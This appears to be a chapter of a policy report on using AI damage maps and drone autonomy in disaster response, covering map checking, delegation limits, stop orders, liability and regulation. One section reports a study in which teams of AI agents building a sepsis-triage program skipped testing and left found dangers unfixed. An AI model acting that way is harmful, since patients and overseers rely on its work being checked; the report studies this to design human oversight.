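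A model that uses satellite pictures cannot simply replace one that uses drone pictures when no drone is available. Manzini and colleagues compared the damage labels that people had given the same 15,814 buildings from drone and satellite pictures after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. The labels disagreed for 29 per cent of the buildings even when the researchers chose the satellite picture that agreed best with the drone picture, and for 32 per cent when they chose the one taken closest in time to the drone flight.

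Satellite labels generally showed less damage than drone labels. Among buildings with major damage in the drone images, about 2.4 times as many received a milder label from satellite images as received the same label. The total number of destroyed buildings was similar in both sources. Satellite images may therefore be good enough for finding a flattened district, but they are a poor basis for telling residents that their roofs are sound.

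People labelling different satellite pictures of the same building disagreed only 7.4 per cent of the time, so inconsistent satellite labelling is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the satellite and drone assessments. The researchers had no repeated drone views to test in the same way, and without ground inspections they could not determine which source was right. The drone pictures were more detailed, but both kinds could miss water damage inside a house.

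CLARKE's test labels came from people looking at drone pictures, so a perfect score would mean that it agreed with those people, who could be wrong. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, officials in Lake Charles, Louisiana, used drone pictures instead of inspecting buildings on the ground. No AI was involved, but people mislabelled the damage and repairable houses were demolished as a result, according to a National Academies study that Manzini and colleagues cite. The agencies then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters.

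The developers are now comparing drone data with FEMA's ground assessments from Hurricane Ian. This could show how often damage labels based on drone imagery are wrong, which matters more to a homeowner than another improvement in the model's macro F1 score.

### What practitioners asked about

The developers trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies. The course covered the limits of aerial pictures, which way the model tends to err, how to plan a drone flight for it, and whom to call for help. The practitioners asked only one question about how the developers had evaluated the model.

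Manzini and colleagues were surprised by this and concluded that the field needs measures closer to what practitioners care about, such as faster and better decisions. They are partly right, because macro F1 does little to help a fire chief decide which street to search. But a fast decision can still send the crew to the wrong street, and the practitioners may have assumed that someone else had dealt with accuracy.

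Trainers could ask practitioners, "If this map marks 20 houses as undamaged, how many would you leave unvisited?" They could then show photographs of those houses taken from the ground. Practitioners who see that they would have missed a family in a ruined house will probably ask how accurate the map is.

Such practice would fit the FEMA National Advisory Council's *Preliminary Damage Assessment Advisory Panel Report* (2024), which recommends that FEMA provide several levels of damage-assessment training, with realistic simulations and instruction in data-collection tools.

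### A checking procedure

At CURSE, one of CLARKE's developers served as data manager. An agency that uses CLARKE without its developers needs a written procedure for whoever takes over that job. The procedure below draws on the failures described above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Check the picture before running the model.** Compare its pixel width with the range in the developers' collection, 1.77 to 12.7 centimetres. Look for long shadows, and note any type of disaster, building or terrain that is rare in the training data.
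2. **Check the outlines in every part of the map.** A good match in the middle says little about the edges. Correct the outlines by hand where they miss the buildings, and add any buildings that the file omits.
3. **Look at every building the model marks as damaged or "un-classified".** Start with those marked as destroyed, since crews may leave for them first.
4. **Look at a random sample of the buildings marked undamaged.** The reviewer should choose a label before seeing the model's, because it is easy to agree with an answer that is already on the screen.
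5. **Have a second person settle the disagreements.** If the errors cluster in one area or one type of building, check all similar buildings or withhold that part of the map.
6. **Label the result "damage visible from the air".** State when the crew took the pictures, how many buildings a person checked and how many labels that person changed.
7. **Compare the labels with what crews find on the ground.** Match them by address and correct the shared map. Never use an aerial label alone to approve a demolition or refuse aid.

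The size of the sample in step 4 determines how much missed damage could remain. If a share $p$ of the buildings marked undamaged are actually damaged, the chance of finding none of them in a random sample of $n$ is about $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls below 5 per cent when $p$ is more than about $3/n$. If the reviewer finds no damage in a sample of 60 buildings, $p$ could therefore still be up to about 5 per cent. With a sample of 300, it could be up to about 1 per cent. This assumes that the reviewer recognises the damage, and it does not cover damage that is invisible from above.

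Manzini and colleagues insist that a casual glance at the output is not enough, partly because unchecked results could expose developers to legal liability. But they do not report how long the checks took at the exercise or after the hurricanes. The next table gives an estimated time for checking the CURSE map with the most buildings, which had 149 outlines. The times per item are assumptions that an agency should replace with its own.

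| Task | Amount of work | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Check the picture and the outlines | One map | 5 minutes |
| Correct the outlines | 42 corrections at 20 seconds, the same rate per building as at Dekle Beach | 14 minutes |
| Look at every building | 149 at 15 seconds | 37 minutes |
| Get a second opinion | 25 buildings at one minute, based on CURSE's overall error rate | 25 minutes |
| Correct the files and write the note | One map | 10 minutes |
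| Total | | About 1.5 hours |

CLARKE took less than six minutes to process the buildings and roads on that map, but the checks would take about 77 minutes if the outlines already fit, as they did in the exercise. A warning about a person in danger should still go out at once, marked as unchecked.

The model saves little work if a person checks all 149 buildings, because the same person could have labelled them from scratch in not much more time. It saves time mainly when the person skips most of the buildings it marked undamaged, but any damage it missed would be among those buildings. On a small map, checking every building is safer.

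Checking every building is impractical after a large hurricane. The training data include 14,326 buildings from Hurricane Ian, and looking at each for 15 seconds would take about 60 hours. If the model marked 48 per cent of them as damaged or "un-classified", the same share as in the developers' whole collection, checking those and a random 300 of the others would take about 30 hours, not counting second opinions or corrections to the outlines. Three trained people could do that in a ten-hour shift. If the sample of 300 turned up no damage, up to about 75 damaged buildings could still be among the 7,400 or so marked undamaged.

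## Deciding how much the system may do without asking

An agency has to decide before a flight which choices the drone's software may make alone. A data manager can spend an hour and a half checking a damage map, but a drone flying at 10 metres a second is 100 metres past a possible survivor after ten seconds. If the software needs permission to turn back, someone must be watching the screen and the radio link must be working.

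Limits on what a drone may do without approval are easier to set for each task than for the whole drone. The same drone can hold its position in wind without approval but still need permission to leave its search area.

### Four questions about each task

Nobody has tested the following questions as a set, but they cover the main ways in which delegation goes wrong.

- **How soon must someone decide?** If the chance passes within seconds, waiting for approval can amount to a refusal.
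- **Can the crew undo a mistake?** A drone can fly a missed strip again, but officials cannot easily turn round a road full of evacuees.
- **Would anyone notice a mistake?** As in the riverbank search, a missed person can go unnoticed for much longer than a false alarm.
- **Could the link to the person fail?** If so, the agency has to write down what happens when nobody answers.

The answers indicate which of three limits fits. The software can act and then report, ask before acting, or only advise. The first suits quick, reversible decisions whose errors would be obvious. If the software normally has to ask, it should never treat a lost connection as approval.

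| Task | Time to decide | Undoing an error | Noticing an error | If the link fails | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly a search grid | Minutes | Easy, if battery and daylight allow | Hard without checking the pictures | Drone follows its preset routine | Acts within the approved area |
| Divert to a possible survivor | Seconds | Easy: resume the grid | Easy, once a person sees the picture | Drone saves the picture and follows its preset routine | Acts, for one short look |
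| Move a drone to another team | Minutes | Partly: flight time is lost | Hard for the team that loses it | Drone stays with its team | Asks first |
| Recommend an evacuation | Minutes to hours | Very hard | Often too late | A named deputy decides | Advises |

A limit works best as a number. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes an imagined military mission in which a driverless vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. Dust slows the vehicle and adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey time, but it does not need to ask because its commanders have already allowed a delay of that size. A drone's limit could likewise be a distance, a height or a number of minutes.

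### The search grid and the crews' errors at Hurricane Ian

Flying a grid is the easiest of the four tasks to delegate, and crews also make mistakes when they do more of the work themselves. *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Murphy, Manzini and Peres, 2024) counted 51 human errors in the logs of 34 missions from the first four days of drone work after Hurricane Ian. Three missions had no recorded error, four failed, and errors delayed or degraded the other 27.

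| How the 51 errors divide | Count |
|---|---|
| Following procedures / configuring or controlling the drone | 35 / 16 |
| Before / during / after the flight | 13 / 3 / 35 |
| Automated flight / flown by hand | 26 / 25 |
| Delayed or degraded the result / stopped the mission from producing one | 46 / 5 |

Most of the errors were clerical. On most missions, crews submitted misnamed files, and the data managers had to work out what each one showed before sending it on. This made some pictures late for the evening planning meeting. Every crew had trained or deployed within the past year and carried the required format on a slip of paper, so another reminder may not help much.

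Software could name the files without asking, since a wrong name is easy to correct. Murphy and colleagues suggest that an assistant for setting up the drone and prompting the crew might be more useful than making the flight more autonomous.

The most serious errors happened during automated flights. By this count, the camera-tilting fault described earlier ruined three mapping missions, not two, and each failure wasted a day. The pilots could have seen the tilt on their screens, but Murphy and colleagues suspect that they trusted the camera because the navigation was working.

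The researchers classed these as human errors because the crews neither noticed the fault nor flew again with other software. They could equally have classed them as failures of automation. Only one failed mission would then be entirely the crew's doing. In that mission, the crew forgot to start recording and did not notice that the data was missing.

The study shows that people make many mistakes, but it doesn't show that automated flight is safer. There were about 1.3 errors per mission with automated flight and 1.5 per mission flown by hand. The logs also contain little information about what happened in the air, because the data managers found most of the errors when they received the files. A near collision with a tree, for example, would probably not be counted.

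Tiredness may have contributed to the rise in procedural errors from 0.2 per mission on the second day to 1.4 on the fourth, when crews should have been getting used to the procedures. Texas A&M Engineering's *Flying drones during disasters may be dangerously fatiguing* (2019) reports that researchers, including Murphy, proposed giving drone pilots the same consideration for rest breaks as airline pilots. Automation does not remove the need for rest, because a tired pilot may also be bad at watching a screen.

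When flying a grid, the software can cover the whole approved area alone if the pilot looks at the pictures from the first strip before it continues. It should also pause if the camera angle differs from the plan.

### Diverting to a possible survivor

A closer look at a possible survivor delays the search only briefly. If each look takes 40 seconds, the drone could have mapped one hectare in that time at the rate used earlier, 250 square metres a second. Five false alarms would use 200 seconds, or more than a fifth of a 15-minute flight. An agency could let the drone make five such checks per flight and require approval for any more.

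Objects found during a search are harder to judge than sightings of people. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2025) describes software that assesses these objects. One AI model describes the object, then a language model rates its relevance to the missing person and proposes where to search next. The software can assign the new search to the drone that found the object, add it to a list shared by all the drones, or ask an operator. In the paper's example, a drone searching for an elderly man who wears glasses finds a broken pair beside a path. The software proposes searching two stretches of trail and part of a lake, and adds them to the shared list.

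Language models can contradict themselves about whether such clues are relevant. In *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, the same University of Notre Dame group (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) showed a model a picture of a damaged blue bicycle and told it that the missing cyclist had been riding a red one. The model gave one answer that the bicycle was relevant and another that it was not.

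Asking the model to check its own answer may only repeat the mistake. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues therefore add a separate program that estimates how likely the missing person is to be in the proposed area. It uses the place they were last seen, the time since then, the terrain, and how people of that type tend to move. Another program works out the time and battery power the search would need. If a proposal fails these checks, it goes to a person.

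While the drone waits for the operator to reply, it carries on with its current task. This is sensible if it has spotted a backpack, which will still be there in ten minutes, but a person in moving water may not be. If the drone may have found a living person, it should stay and watch while it asks the operator what to do.

The drone should not leave its cleared airspace without permission, even for an urgent find, because a helicopter may be flying outside it. Cleland-Huang and colleagues similarly require human approval before a drone enters prohibited airspace.

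### Moving drones between teams

When a drone is sent to another team, the team that loses it may not know it has gone, so the move may be harder to reverse than it looks. The software can propose the move, but the operations section chief should approve it and tell both teams. The software could make simpler changes alone, such as swapping a drone with a low battery for another from the same team.

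*UAVGENT* (2026) gives a language model much more freedom. In its search scenarios, the model assigns each drone an area to search, then another if the drone finds nothing. When a drone finds the missing person, the model sends all the others to surround the spot. This may suit a search for one hiker, but in a flood with many people missing, one detection, true or false, would stop the search everywhere else.

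In Merritt and colleagues' prototype, a person previews and approves each movement, as described earlier. The prototype also has an agent that handles scheduled jobs, such as bringing all drones home at 18:00, and another that summarises each completed command. The stored summaries let an operator say "move it to the main building" without naming the drone again. If a summary is wrong, the system could select the wrong drone, so the preview should show the drone's number and its position on the map.

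Although the paper reports live control of drones, the trial it cites was of a ground vehicle. It does not specify a stop order.

Other researchers have flown real drones with language models, mostly in simple tests. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), models from several companies each made a drone take off inside a cage, move about a metre in a random direction and land. *Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field* (2025) reports harder outdoor missions. The drone completed three of four correctly at the first attempt, and the ground robots completed 12 of 14. The ground robots' failures came from lost communications and errors in their position estimates.

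The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten AI models. At each step, the model received a picture from the drone and chose whether to move, turn, pause to plan, or signal that it had reached the target. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded in 64 per cent of simulated runs with one drone.

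On a real drone, the same model reached stationary targets in nine of ten flights but failed in all ten with a moving target. It had taken about 3.5 seconds per step in simulation, and the real video and command links added to the delay. A much smaller model, which the researchers trained for the task, took 0.6 seconds and succeeded in 11 of 20 real flights. Even the simulated targets moved at no more than 0.3 metres a second, far slower than a flooded river would carry a person.

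Park and colleagues then simulated four drones. Every model without special training did better when it gave written orders to four AI pilots than when it flew all four drones itself. All the pilots were copies of one fast model, Gemini Robotics-ER 2, so part of the gain may have come from better pilots. But that model succeeded in 23 of 30 runs when it commanded copies of itself, up from 16 when it flew all the drones, which suggests that dividing the work helped.

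In real flights, the researchers used only two drones because a larger number would interfere with one another's Wi-Fi. The drones had to read numbers on three signs, add them up and find the place marked with the total. The best of the three commanders succeeded in five of six attempts, another in three, and the last in one.

A run counted as a success if a drone correctly announced its arrival at least once, no matter how many false announcements came before. In a rescue, each false announcement could send a boat to the wrong place. The results therefore support letting a language model propose where drones should go, but they do not show how often false announcements would waste a crew's time.

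### Recommending an evacuation

Evacuation software can alert the commander as soon as a forecast changes, map the streets at risk and draft the warning telling the public to leave. An official with the legal authority should decide whether to issue it.

*Keeping Humans in the Loop*, an article by Justin Kates and Emily Martuscello in Domestic Preparedness, describes a hypothetical flash flood in which software acts before officials do. Forecasting software predicts the flood and sends alerts to residents' phones, while a navigation app gives them routes out. People start leaving while officials are still meeting, and the officials then have to check the routes and make their own messages match. Some residents might be safer for having left early, but nobody has decided whether the roads can take them.

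Requiring approval can also lead to deaths if it depends on one phone call, as the lost evacuation message in Gatlinburg showed. The agency should name a deputy who can issue a prepared warning if the operations centre does not answer within a set time, so that when a link fails, the decision goes to another person rather than to the software.

Officials can also approve a simple trigger in advance, such as a siren that sounds when a river reaches a certain height. They can test the gauge and explain the siren to residents before the flood. A language model that weighs dozens of reports during the flood is much harder to test.

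### When approval is worth the wait

The case for letting the system act without asking is strongest when communication links fail, opportunities pass quickly and staff are scarce. After Katrina, Coast Guard crews did well without waiting for detailed orders, though they had years of shared training. A drone that needed approval for every turn would also keep an operator busy with decisions the autopilot makes well.

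The best evidence for approval comes from a simulation. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), ten operators directed three simulated drones that mapped an area, searched for survivors and relayed communications. Each operator tried four methods in ten scenarios, for 400 trials in total. The reported times are averages.

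| Method | Successful missions (of 100) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the flight program | 87 | 21.6 minutes |
| Language model alone | 11 | 6.6 minutes |
| Model with rescue guidance and worked examples | 62 | 6.5 minutes |
| The same, with operator approval | 94 | 7.7 minutes |

Requiring an operator's approval prevented 32 of the 38 failures and added about 76 seconds to each mission. Half of the 38 were collisions with zones of strong wind that appeared during the mission. An operator who received a weather alert could tell the software to avoid the area, so approval helped partly because the operator had information that the software lacked. Sending the alert straight to the software might have prevented some of the same failures.

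The language model was also small and old by 2026 standards, and a newer one might need less correction. The study leaves unclear how approval affects the operator's workload, because its results table and text contradict each other. The table gives a workload score of 28.3 with approval and 42.8 without it, but the text says approval raised the score from 28.3 to 42.8.

Approval has a cost that a planner can compare with its benefit. Let $q$ be the chance that a proposal is wrong, $r$ the share of wrong proposals that the approver stops, $L$ the loss from carrying out a wrong one, and $C$ the cost of waiting. Approval is worth having when

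$$q\,r\,L > C.$$

This leaves out good proposals that the approver wrongly rejects. For a 40-second look at a possible survivor, $L$ is small and $C$ may be a life, so the drone should go without waiting for approval. For an evacuation, $L$ is large enough to justify some delay even if the software is usually right.

Critics of requiring approval at each step argue that a hurried person adds little, which means a low $r$ in this formula. An experiment described in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) partly supports them. When people had 10 seconds to consider a wrong AI answer, they disagreed with it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent when they had 25 seconds. The hurried people still caught nearly half of the errors, but they missed too many for an agency to treat their approval as a guarantee.

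The experiment's researchers proposed giving people more time when the AI reports low confidence. This helps only if the confidence score is reliable, since a model can report high confidence in a wrong answer. An agency could instead give people more time when an error would do more harm.

The agency also has to limit the number of requests. At 25 seconds each, one person could answer at most 144 an hour while doing nothing else. If requests arrive faster than staff can consider them, the agency should fly fewer drones or let the system make more of the harmless choices itself.

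Domfeh and Dancy reviewed 51 studies of people and AI in disasters and found no settled way to divide decisions between the two. They sorted the studies into four groups: decision support, coordination of tasks and resources, trust and transparency, and simulation and training. Many of the systems had been tested only in narrow settings, and Domfeh and Dancy considered human oversight of automated planning an unresolved problem. They also found it unclear whether an AI's explanations help people under stress.

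The review cannot show which arrangement works best, because it does not compare the studies on a common measure. It also includes some mainly conceptual papers, although its rules excluded purely theoretical work.

### Does a team of AI agents check itself?

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for caution if an agency wants to save staff time by having AI agents check one another. The study compared single agents with teams in which one agent coordinated eight others, all running on the same model.

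In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep costs below a limit, but no program could do both. Programs written by teams generally missed more cases than those written by single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. With two weaker models, the gaps were about one and five points.

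Each of the eight agents had one part to build. The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix a danger when an agent found one. These differences statistically accounted for about 84 per cent of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in a task where agents built a program to recommend news articles.

The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, and have the coordinator write a document listing the safety requirements. That document seems to have made the agents' choices more cautious, though it did not make them test more. Group chats and peer reviews among the agents did not reliably help.

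This resembles incident command, which also divides work into fixed roles and has a safety officer who can stop dangerous work. But Srinivasan and colleagues also tried making agents report safety concerns to the coordinator, which is closer to the normal chain of command, and this did not reliably close the gap. Their safety lead could also rewrite another agent's work, whereas a safety officer who grounds a drone does not take over its controls.

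The comparison is also weak because copies of one model may share the same blind spots, whereas a safety officer and a pilot have different training. The researchers tested only Anthropic's models, on software and consulting tasks that involved no aircraft or emergencies. Their results are still a good reason to check the combined plan as well as each drone's part of it, since two routes that are safe separately can cross at the same height. Conventional software can check for such crossings before launch, and a named person should be responsible for running it.

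### The stop order

People need a way to stop the software, however much it is allowed to do alone. Anyone working on the response who sees a danger should be able to order a stop without first proving they are right. The drone's next action depends on the reason for the stop.

| Reason | Who usually gives the order | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| A crewed aircraft is coming | Air boss | Lands on the nearest clear ground |
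| The software is behaving oddly | Pilot | Holds position while the pilot takes manual control |
| The task is wrong or no longer needed | Division supervisor or operations section chief | Holds position, then returns when the route is clear |
| The pilot has lost the link | Nobody can reach the drone | Follows the routine set before launch, while the air boss keeps others clear |

The caller gives the order to the pilot by voice, on the radio channel the crew tested before launch, with a phone as backup. The caller says "stop", then the drone's call sign, then "land" or "hold". The pilot repeats the order, carries it out and reports when the drone has landed or stopped. If the caller does not know the call sign, every drone in the area stops.

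The pilot should use a switch that acts directly on the flight controls, without going through a language model. In simulations by Park and colleagues, a large model flying four drones took about 7 seconds per step. A helicopter at 100 knots covers 360 metres in that time. A pilot with several drones needs one switch for each drone and another for all of them, and the drones should hold at different heights to stay out of one another's way.

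A stop must also cancel waiting commands and scheduled jobs. Otherwise, an instruction to photograph a bridge every hour could launch the drone again while a helicopter is lifting someone from the water. The drone stays stopped until the person who ordered the stop, or their replacement, releases it and the air boss clears it to fly. Meanwhile, planning staff mark the unfinished part of its area as unsearched.

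For software that drafts evacuation messages, the commander needs an equivalent order that blocks any message not yet sent. Staff would have to correct any message already sent, so they should prepare a correction before turning the system on.

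## Assigning responsibility and learning from errors

Once a dispatcher has acted on a wrong map label, an order to ground the drone cannot undo the error, and the people who made the map may not know who used it. At the CURSE exercise, potentially anyone in the incident command could open the finished maps, and according to Manzini and colleagues, the emergency managers expected them to be right.

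### One wrong road

Suppose a team works this way after a real hurricane. Trees cast shadows across Harbour Road, and the model marks the road as totally damaged although it is intact. A dispatcher opens the map and sends an ambulance another way. The detour adds eleven minutes, and the patient dies.

| Person | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Drone pilot | The road looked clear and the sun was low | Flown nearer midday if possible, or sent a note that the road was open |
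| Data manager | The map had a red line over what looked like an ordinary road | Corrected the label or withheld the road map |
| Developer | The road model often mistakes shadows for damage | Switched the road labels off |
| Agency running the store | People outside the planning section could open the map | Limited access and recorded who opened it |
| Dispatcher | The map showed a closed road and carried no warning | Asked a crew near the road |
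| Incident commander | The response was using AI maps | Banned ambulance detours based on unchecked labels |

Only the data manager saw both the road and the label, since the pilot saw just the road and the dispatcher just the label. However, the developer could have prevented the error with the least effort, because switching off the road labels works for every map, whereas a data manager has to find each mistake separately. An agency that runs the model without its developers also needs someone to tell the data manager about the model's known faults.

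Manzini and colleagues write that pilots and data managers are responsible for making sure their products have none of the known faults, because nobody can predict who will use those products. This asks too much of the pilots. According to the same paper, lighting is the only cause of wrong labels that pilots can do anything about. They cannot correct a misplaced road line in a public map file, and they never see the labels.

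### Could the patient's family sue?

Manzini and colleagues also argue that using CLARKE without human oversight "may be a form of negligent misrepresentation". In US law, this roughly means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and is harmed as a result. They argue that the developers may be liable for harm if they neither correct emergency managers' expectations about the system's accuracy nor restrict how people use it. The paper cites a textbook on AI law to support this, but no court case.

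The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of common law that many US courts follow, has separate rules for financial losses and physical harm. The rule for physical harm fits the patient better because it can cover a third person whom the source of the information should have expected to put in danger. The family would have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care, that the dispatcher reasonably trusted the map, and that the patient would have lived if the ambulance had taken the direct road.

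Carelessness might be the easiest to show, since the developers have said in print that the road model is not ready for use. A clear warning on the map would make the dispatcher's trust look less reasonable. Causation is probably the hardest to show, because many patients who need an ambulance urgently would die even without a detour.

Immunity is a bigger obstacle. Most of the people in the example work for public bodies, which are immune from lawsuits except where the law allows them. The Federal Tort Claims Act permits many negligence claims against the US government but excludes those arising from misrepresentation or from policy judgements. The misrepresentation exclusion has limits. In *Reminga v. United States* (1980), a federal appeals court held the government liable for a flight chart that showed a television tower in the wrong place.

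CLARKE's developers mostly work for Texas A&M, a state university. Texas allows some injury claims over the use of vehicles and tangible property, but its Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that information is not tangible property, so a claim based only on a false map would probably fail there. Florida allows more negligence claims, but caps damages and generally protects individual employees unless they acted in bad faith, maliciously or with wanton disregard for safety.

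A private company selling the same model would usually lack this immunity. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), for example, another appeals court treated a commercial flight chart as a product and upheld a finding that it was defective. The company would probably point to its contract, since software contracts often provide the product "as is", cap damages and make the customer responsible for checking the output. These terms may stop the agency from recovering its own losses, but they don't bind the patient's family, who never signed them. If the agency has also promised to cover claims against the company, taxpayers could end up paying for the company's mistake.

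The argument about misrepresentation therefore gives a private developer a good reason to insist on human checks. It gives a public university or a county less reason to do so, and an agency cannot count on lawsuits to expose its errors. Courts have also had few cases to consider. In *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters*, Pouresmaeil, Afroogh and Jiao (2025) knew of no widely publicised disaster that AI had wholly or partly caused.

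### When the nearest person takes the blame

If the case became public, people would probably focus on the data manager who released the map. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation.

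One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators made the accident much worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the steam generator tanks, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. The managers had also known for weeks that a filter kept clogging, but chose not to shut the reactor down. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

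A second case shows why the idea is open to dispute. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. This looks like a moral crumple zone, but the NTSB found that the driver had been looking at a phone. It also criticised Uber for poor supervision and doing too little to prevent such inattention. The driver and the company can both be at fault, and blaming only the system risks excusing a careless person.

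The concept also doesn't determine how much blame is fair. It applies when somebody had limited control, so an investigator first has to work out how much control they had. People also don't always blame the human. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues found that when only the driver or only the car erred, people put more blame on the one that erred. When both erred, people blamed the machine less. In the Harbour Road case, both the human and the machine erred, since the model made the mistake and the data manager missed it.

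Whether the data manager deserves the blame depends largely on working conditions. Blame is fair if the agency allowed enough time to check a map and the power to withhold it, and the data manager released it without looking. But checking the largest CURSE map would take an estimated hour and a half. If the agency hands over ten maps of that size at six o'clock and wants them back by eight, the data manager will have to sign most of them without a proper check.

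Early news coverage can assign blame before anyone has examined the evidence. Flying Magazine's *Drone Strikes Rescue Helicopter Amid Texas Flood Response* repeated officials' false claim that a private drone had hit the helicopter at Ingram. An agency would do better to announce what happened and say it does not yet know why.

### The law in late 2026

In the US, part 107 of the FAA's rules, which covers most small drones, makes the remote pilot in command directly responsible for the operation and gives them final authority over it. Pilots of public aircraft have a similar duty under part 91. Part 107 also requires the pilot to report an accident to the FAA within ten days if it causes serious injury, loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone.

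*NTSB Issues Final Report On Black Hawk/Drone Collision*, in Plane & Pilot, reports that the NTSB gave the probable cause of the 2017 Staten Island collision as the drone pilot's failure to see and avoid the helicopter, although the pilot was 2.5 miles (4 kilometres) away. A pilot's flight duties concern the aircraft and don't make the pilot responsible for a label that software puts on the drone's pictures an hour after landing.

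The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. According to *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), these include AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, and systems that triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) suggest that emergency services can include search and rescue organisations and some disaster operation centres. The examples in the guidelines are similar to the tools a drone team would use.

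| What the system does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Models how a wildfire may spread, with no link to dispatch | Outside the category |
| Helps to plan where crews should wait before a fire or flood, with analysts and the commander confirming the plan | Inside it, but exempt |
| Combines data from responders, drones and sensors to show a commander where casualties are, without ranking them | Inside it, but exempt |
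| Clearly recommends how to allocate staff to contain a wildfire | High-risk, even if people make the decision |

The examples do not include a damage map. A map of damaged roofs for planning a later survey would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. A road map intended to direct ambulances might be covered, because it evaluates the roads and influences where crews go. The classification depends on the intended use, so a developer should state whether dispatchers may rely on the map. If an agency uses the map for a high-risk purpose the developer did not intend, the agency can take on the developer's duties under the Act.

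The EU had planned to apply these rules from August 2026, but in July it postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The guidelines are less settled. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

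Once the rules apply, high-risk systems must record events automatically, and the organisations using them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Developers must report serious incidents, including deaths to which the AI contributed indirectly. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also applies to providers outside the EU, such as a Texas developer, if they place a system on the EU market. A separate directive lets people claim for harm from defective software, including AI, without proving negligence. It covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026.

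**US federal agencies.** In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It defines a system as "high-impact" if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, and presumes that safety-critical functions of emergency services qualify. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place for such systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, operator training and human oversight. Agencies must stop using a system that does not comply, although their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

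The memorandum would cover FEMA if it used a damage model to decide where to send rescuers. It does not bind counties or state universities, which fly most of the drones and run CLARKE, but they can copy the federal practices into their own policies or contracts.

### Why agencies keep finding the same lessons

Even a fair ruling on Harbour Road would not stop another county from making the same mistake. Donahue and Tuohy asked why emergency agencies have to relearn lessons, and compared two decades of reviews with the experience of eleven incident managers. The managers named command, communications, planning, resource management and public information as recurring problems, which closely matched the problems in the reviews.

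According to the study, an agency learns by identifying a problem, finding its cause, devising a new procedure, practising it and making it routine. Agencies often feel they have finished once they have written the review. Many skip the practice, and under stress their crews go back to old habits. A chief from Oklahoma City, which had been through the 1995 bombing, described being surprised by the same problems at the next major incident: "Turned out we didn't really learn what we thought we had."

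The road model is a small example of a lesson identified but not yet applied. Before CURSE, researchers had documented that the model was sensitive to misplaced road lines and knew that alignment software might help, but the version used in the exercise still lacked that software.

Leaders also fear being punished for admitting mistakes, so they strip reviews of the details another agency would need. Agencies may write accounts that contradict each other, and no independent body decides which is right. The managers also wanted to read about near misses and solutions but found few of either.

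Emergency services can change quickly. After the school shooting at Columbine in 1999, police tactical teams across the United States rewrote their procedures within 18 months. The managers credited frightened parents, a police department willing to admit it had handled the attack badly, and a national police network that sent the new procedure to every department. Fire departments adopted rapid intervention teams only after five years and many firefighter deaths, although many in the fire service already knew the teams were needed.

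The proposed remedies fall under three headings:

- **Exercises.** Agencies would tell participants beforehand what they expect, start with small, slow exercises, and add difficulty later. The managers said that many exercises felt like tests designed to embarrass them.
- **A national institute.** Its analysts would collect reviews in a common format, resolve contradictions, test proposed changes and send the results to every agency.
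- **Incentives.** Federal and state grants would depend on having a working system for learning lessons.

Donahue and Tuohy did not test these remedies. All eleven managers came from large cities or had run very large incidents, and they stood to benefit from federal money and protection from lawsuits. Still, their account of fear fits the evidence that reviews leave out details, and better exercises are cheap to try.

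Donahue and Tuohy want the law to exempt lesson reports from freedom of information requests and limit their use in lawsuits, regulatory enforcement and staff discipline. This proposal is harder to accept in full, because while the protection might lead the data manager to admit having skipped a check, it might also keep the patient's family from ever finding out.

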